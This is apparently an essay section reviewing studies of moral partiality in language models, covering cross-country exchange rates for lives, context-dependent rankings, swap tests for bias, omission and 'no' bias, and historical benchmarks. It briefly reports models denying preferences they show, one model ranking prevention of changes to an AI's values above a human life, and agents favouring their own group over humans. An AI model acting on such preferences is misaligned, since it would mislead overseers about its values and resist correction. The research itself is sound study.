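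All these models are now old, but the scale would have a limitation with newer models too, because it measures how much sacrifice people think morality demands as well as how impartial they are. Someone who thinks charity is optional, but who would choose between recipients without favouritism, would get a low score. A model also has no money, so it loses nothing by agreeing that people should give away what they can spare.

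A more recent comparison appears to favour models. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scored people and models from 0 to 100 on criteria from moral philosophy. People scored 73 on universalisability (whether everyone could act on the same principle), while GPT-5 scored 91, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88 and Qwen 3.5 84. However, GPT-5 outscored people on all 14 criteria, including honesty and moderation, so its advantage was not specific to impartiality. It may have scored higher because it gave fuller answers. A universal principle can also permit partiality, as "everyone may put their own country first" does.

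### Choices between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at choices instead of principles. Their method for working out how a model trades one country's lives against another's has four steps:

1. Ask the model many times which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another. Present the options in both orders.
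2. Find the utilities that best predict the choices. The researchers assume that the utility of outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. For each country, fit a curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives.
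4. Find the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have the same height. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's stated principles.

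GPT-4o therefore differs from most Americans, who presumably do not value American lives least, but it is not impartial. The result also counts against the simplest version of the inheritance view, because a model that had just absorbed national loyalty from American raters should have ranked American lives highest.

The ten-to-one figure sounds like extreme favouritism, but the logarithm makes it hard to interpret. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(gap/a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. A rate of ten therefore needs a gap of 2.3a. Suppose the random variation in each comparison has a standard deviation of one. These two models would have the same exchange rate:

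| | Slope a = 1 | Slope a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one life in Japan over one in the United States | 99% of the time | 68% of the time |
| Saves two lives over one in the same country | 76% of the time | 56% of the time |

The model on the left strongly favours Japan. The one on the right favours it mildly, but its choices depend little on the number of lives, so it takes many extra lives to outweigh a small preference. People often neglect numbers too, so the study needed human answers to the same questions. Its comparisons with politicians used politicians simulated by a language model.

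*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether such rankings are stable. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, sometimes with no context and sometimes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the results in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature. All five models treated poorer countries most favourably when writing a video blog script and richer countries most favourably when given no context. Earlier studies mostly asked questions without context, so they probably overstated the models' usual preference for rich countries.

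In another experiment the models chose among 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world. Their broad priorities hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings in different contexts. But 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and human lives were among the least stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Mazeika and colleagues' ten-to-one figure is a ratio between numbers of lives, not utilities, so we cannot simply divide it by 2.47.

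Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog and for none in the other contexts. An impartial norm would not value a life in a region differently depending on the kind of document requested. Because the rankings vary with context, a single test can make a model look more or less fair than it usually is.

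A forced choice may also reveal little about what a model does in its ordinary work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly, such as saving members of a favoured religion or country. It found no such effect in 8,400 blind comparisons of quality, more than half of which were ties. This is reassuring for someone in C who asks for help with a letter. The result would matter less if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat, because that task would be a forced choice.

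### Changing only who is involved

Swap tests measure partiality more directly than any of these methods, although someone still has to decide which differences should not matter. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) wrote 550 sentences in 27 versions each, differing only in gender and pronouns, and had models from six families judge whether the conduct described was fair. The best-performing model was up to 19.6% more likely to judge the conduct fair when the sentence was about a single non-binary person. Some of the biases appeared in all six families.

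Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race and sex. All nine showed significant biases, but the direction varied with the model and the dilemma. Openly released models tended to favour marginalised groups more strongly. Like the contrary model in the example, they may have overcorrected for a prejudice they had learned to avoid.

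These results show that the models were not fully impartial. They do not show that people are more impartial, since people also judge the same act differently depending on who did it. To test this, researchers would have to give each version of a sentence to a different group of people, so that nobody could notice the swap, and compare the gap between the groups' judgments with the models' gap. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the models' difference of 19.6% is smaller or larger than people's.

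Models can also favour their own group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), language-model agents belonged to groups and used a table of options to divide rewards between recipients. Their choices were more biased when the recipients came from different groups than when both came from the same one. The bias survived when the researchers reversed the order of the table, so a preference for one side of the table does not fully explain it. It was weaker when the agents believed they were dealing with humans. Psychologists have used similar tables since the 1970s to show that people favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily. The agents clearly share this tendency, but the study does not establish whether theirs is stronger or weaker than people's.

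### Inaction and the word "no"

The most careful comparison of models with people concerns other biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested models and a representative sample of 285 people from the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

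Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did. This is probably the best evidence that models are less partial than people in any respect, but the simple explanation is that a model loses nothing by recommending restraint. The fairest comparison would be with people who are advising a stranger and also have nothing to lose.

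In the other 13 dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing. A further study with 474 people found that most models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" when you ask whether to leave the call and "no" again when you ask whether to stay on it. The researchers found both biases in the models again in a study with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

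Cheung and colleagues also looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, one that Meta had trained as a chatbot, and one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. Training on human preferences had apparently given it a fault that people lack, as had happened with the reward models that rated jargon more highly than people did. Maier told Dolan that developers cannot rely on people's ratings of answers to detect such biases, and need to test models for inconsistency.

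Neither bias is favouritism in Gert's sense, because the person who benefits from inaction may belong to any group. A bias towards inaction can still benefit some groups over others, because it tends to preserve any existing rules that favour A and B.

Larger models may be less prone to omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 moral dilemmas in two versions each. In one version of an example, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend will put it down only if the driver says so. In the other, the friend will put it down unless the driver says stop. A model shows omission bias if it answers "no" to intervening in both versions, although the deer then suffers in one and dies in the other. The rate was 55% for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and 30% for one with 27 billion. It fell from 49% to 11% between a small and a large Llama, and from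 27% to 17% between two Qwen models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, at 6%, but it chose to intervene in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent.

Cheung and colleagues' work exposes a flaw in this test. Doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model biased towards the word "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated such effects by independently varying the question, the order of the answers and the labels in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position. When Huang used neutral labels such as "A" and "B", the model showed no clear bias towards rejection.

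GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem when it answered without reasoning. Its bias between "yes" and "no" was close to zero, so it would have passed the usual check, but with neutral labels it favoured approving over rejecting by 0.42. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

Huang also found that models answer more consistently when they rate how acceptable each option is on a numerical scale. Their ratings varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across different wordings, and agreed well with their free-text decisions, as classified by another model. So at least some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the yes-or-no format, and developers could get a much more stable measure of how a model ranks A, B and C by asking for ratings. But a model whose ratings were perfectly stable could still rank C last. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better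 decision makers* makes a similar argument about cognitive biases in general, and adds that choosing which ones to remove is an ethical decision.

### Loyalty, religion and variety

Other studies compare the values of models and people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses a theory that moral judgments draw on separate concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 acts from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models judged unfairness and lack of care more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less severely. The gap was largest for disloyalty. For most companies, the more capable models' ratings were further from the human ratings.

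This does not show that models are becoming more impartial, even though loyalty means favouring one's own side. One of the disloyal acts was an employee joking with competitors about the company's bad year. A model that finds the joke fairly harmless may care less about loyalty, or more about honesty, as Kirgis suggests, but it may still not judge an employee of an American company and an employee of a Chinese one alike. To test that, Kirgis would have had to swap the companies. A partialist would add that a model with too little regard for loyalty has made a moral mistake rather than overcome a bias.

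The gap probably does not arise because models fail to understand loyalty; they can recognise a concern and still give it a different weight. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models and found that they distinguish moral concerns such as loyalty much as people do. The distinctions emerge in pretraining, and later training changes them selectively.

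Reward models lean in a similar direction. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models and four general language models acting as judges. The models chose between answers that expressed opposite values on questions from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in more than 100 countries. All six preferred answers that gave God little importance, expressed little national pride and did not call for more respect for authority. As a group, they favoured secular values and put self-expression above physical and economic security. Of about 94,000 survey respondents, 29% held that combination of values, while 41% held the reverse.

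This is a kind of partiality, because it affects whose opinions a trained model will express. When Ghate and colleagues described a user's values to the models and asked them to pick the answer the user would like, the models were also 1–2% more accurate for secular users. The difference is small, but it adds to the disadvantage religious users already have from a default that suits other people.

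The six models also agreed with one another more than the survey's respondents did. Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern across 23 models, whose utilities became more alike as they became more capable. They suspect overlapping training text is the reason. Models that learned from the same text could also share its prejudices, so their agreement is little evidence of impartiality.

The uniformity has limits. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared how readily different models accept harming someone directly to save others, and found large differences. A Gemma model accepted it much more readily than GPT-4.1 did. So models may share broad priorities and still differ on the questions that divide philosophers.

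Where models are more uniform than people, the effect on C depends on what the models agree on. If 100 nurses in different hospitals decide whom to treat first, and 80 of them discount C, a patient from C has a one in five chance of meeting a nurse who does not. If all the hospitals adopt one model, either every patient from C is discounted or none is.

### Whether history offers a test

Comparisons with people alive today cannot identify a model that has overcome a bias nearly everyone shares. History might help, because people have abandoned some norms that once seemed obvious. Suppose a model were trained only on moral judgments from 1750, when most Europeans with any power accepted slavery. If it produced the norm that enslaved people's interests count equally, that norm would be more impartial than its sources, and we could now recognise it as such.

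*ProgressGym*, published by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues in 2024, is an attempt to build tests of this kind. It provides 18 language models that represent the values of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st. Its challenges include following values as they change, predicting the next change from earlier ones, and handling the way AI systems and people influence each other's values.

However, Qiu and colleagues made these models by training versions of Meta's Llama 3 further on each century's texts, and Llama 3 had already been trained on later writing, including writing about abolition. A strict test would need a model trained from scratch only on text written up to the chosen date. Much less text survives from before 1750 than a modern model is trained on, so such a model would be weak, and its failure would provide little evidence about what a capable learner could do.

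Prediction also differs from moral insight. A learner could notice that more people had been gaining rights and predict that the trend would continue, without having any reason to think the trend was good. Trends also reverse, as when the United States banned alcohol in 1920 after decades of moral campaigning and lifted the ban in 1933. In 1927 its Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom the state considered unfit. In a benchmark built that year, sterilisation might have been classed as progress, and a learner that rejected it would have scored lower. A benchmark built today has the same weakness, because its answers are based on what people now believe.

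Researchers could avoid part of this problem by stating the norm in advance instead of using present opinion as the answer key. The norm might be that a person's legal status should not affect how much their pain matters. Researchers could then give the historical learner a swap test that replaces a free person with an enslaved one. If the learner's verdicts changed less than those in the texts it had read, it would be more impartial than its sources by that norm, regardless of later opinion. The norm would still come from the present, but people could see it and argue about it.

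Such tests would also need to include causes that failed. A few people condemned slavery long before most did, so the right answer was already in the record as a minority view. A learner that imitated the majority would miss it, while one that sided with every reforming minority would be right about slavery but wrong about many forgotten movements. There are also few great moral changes to test. If a learner predicted eight out of ten correctly, we could not be very confident in it, because coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 18.
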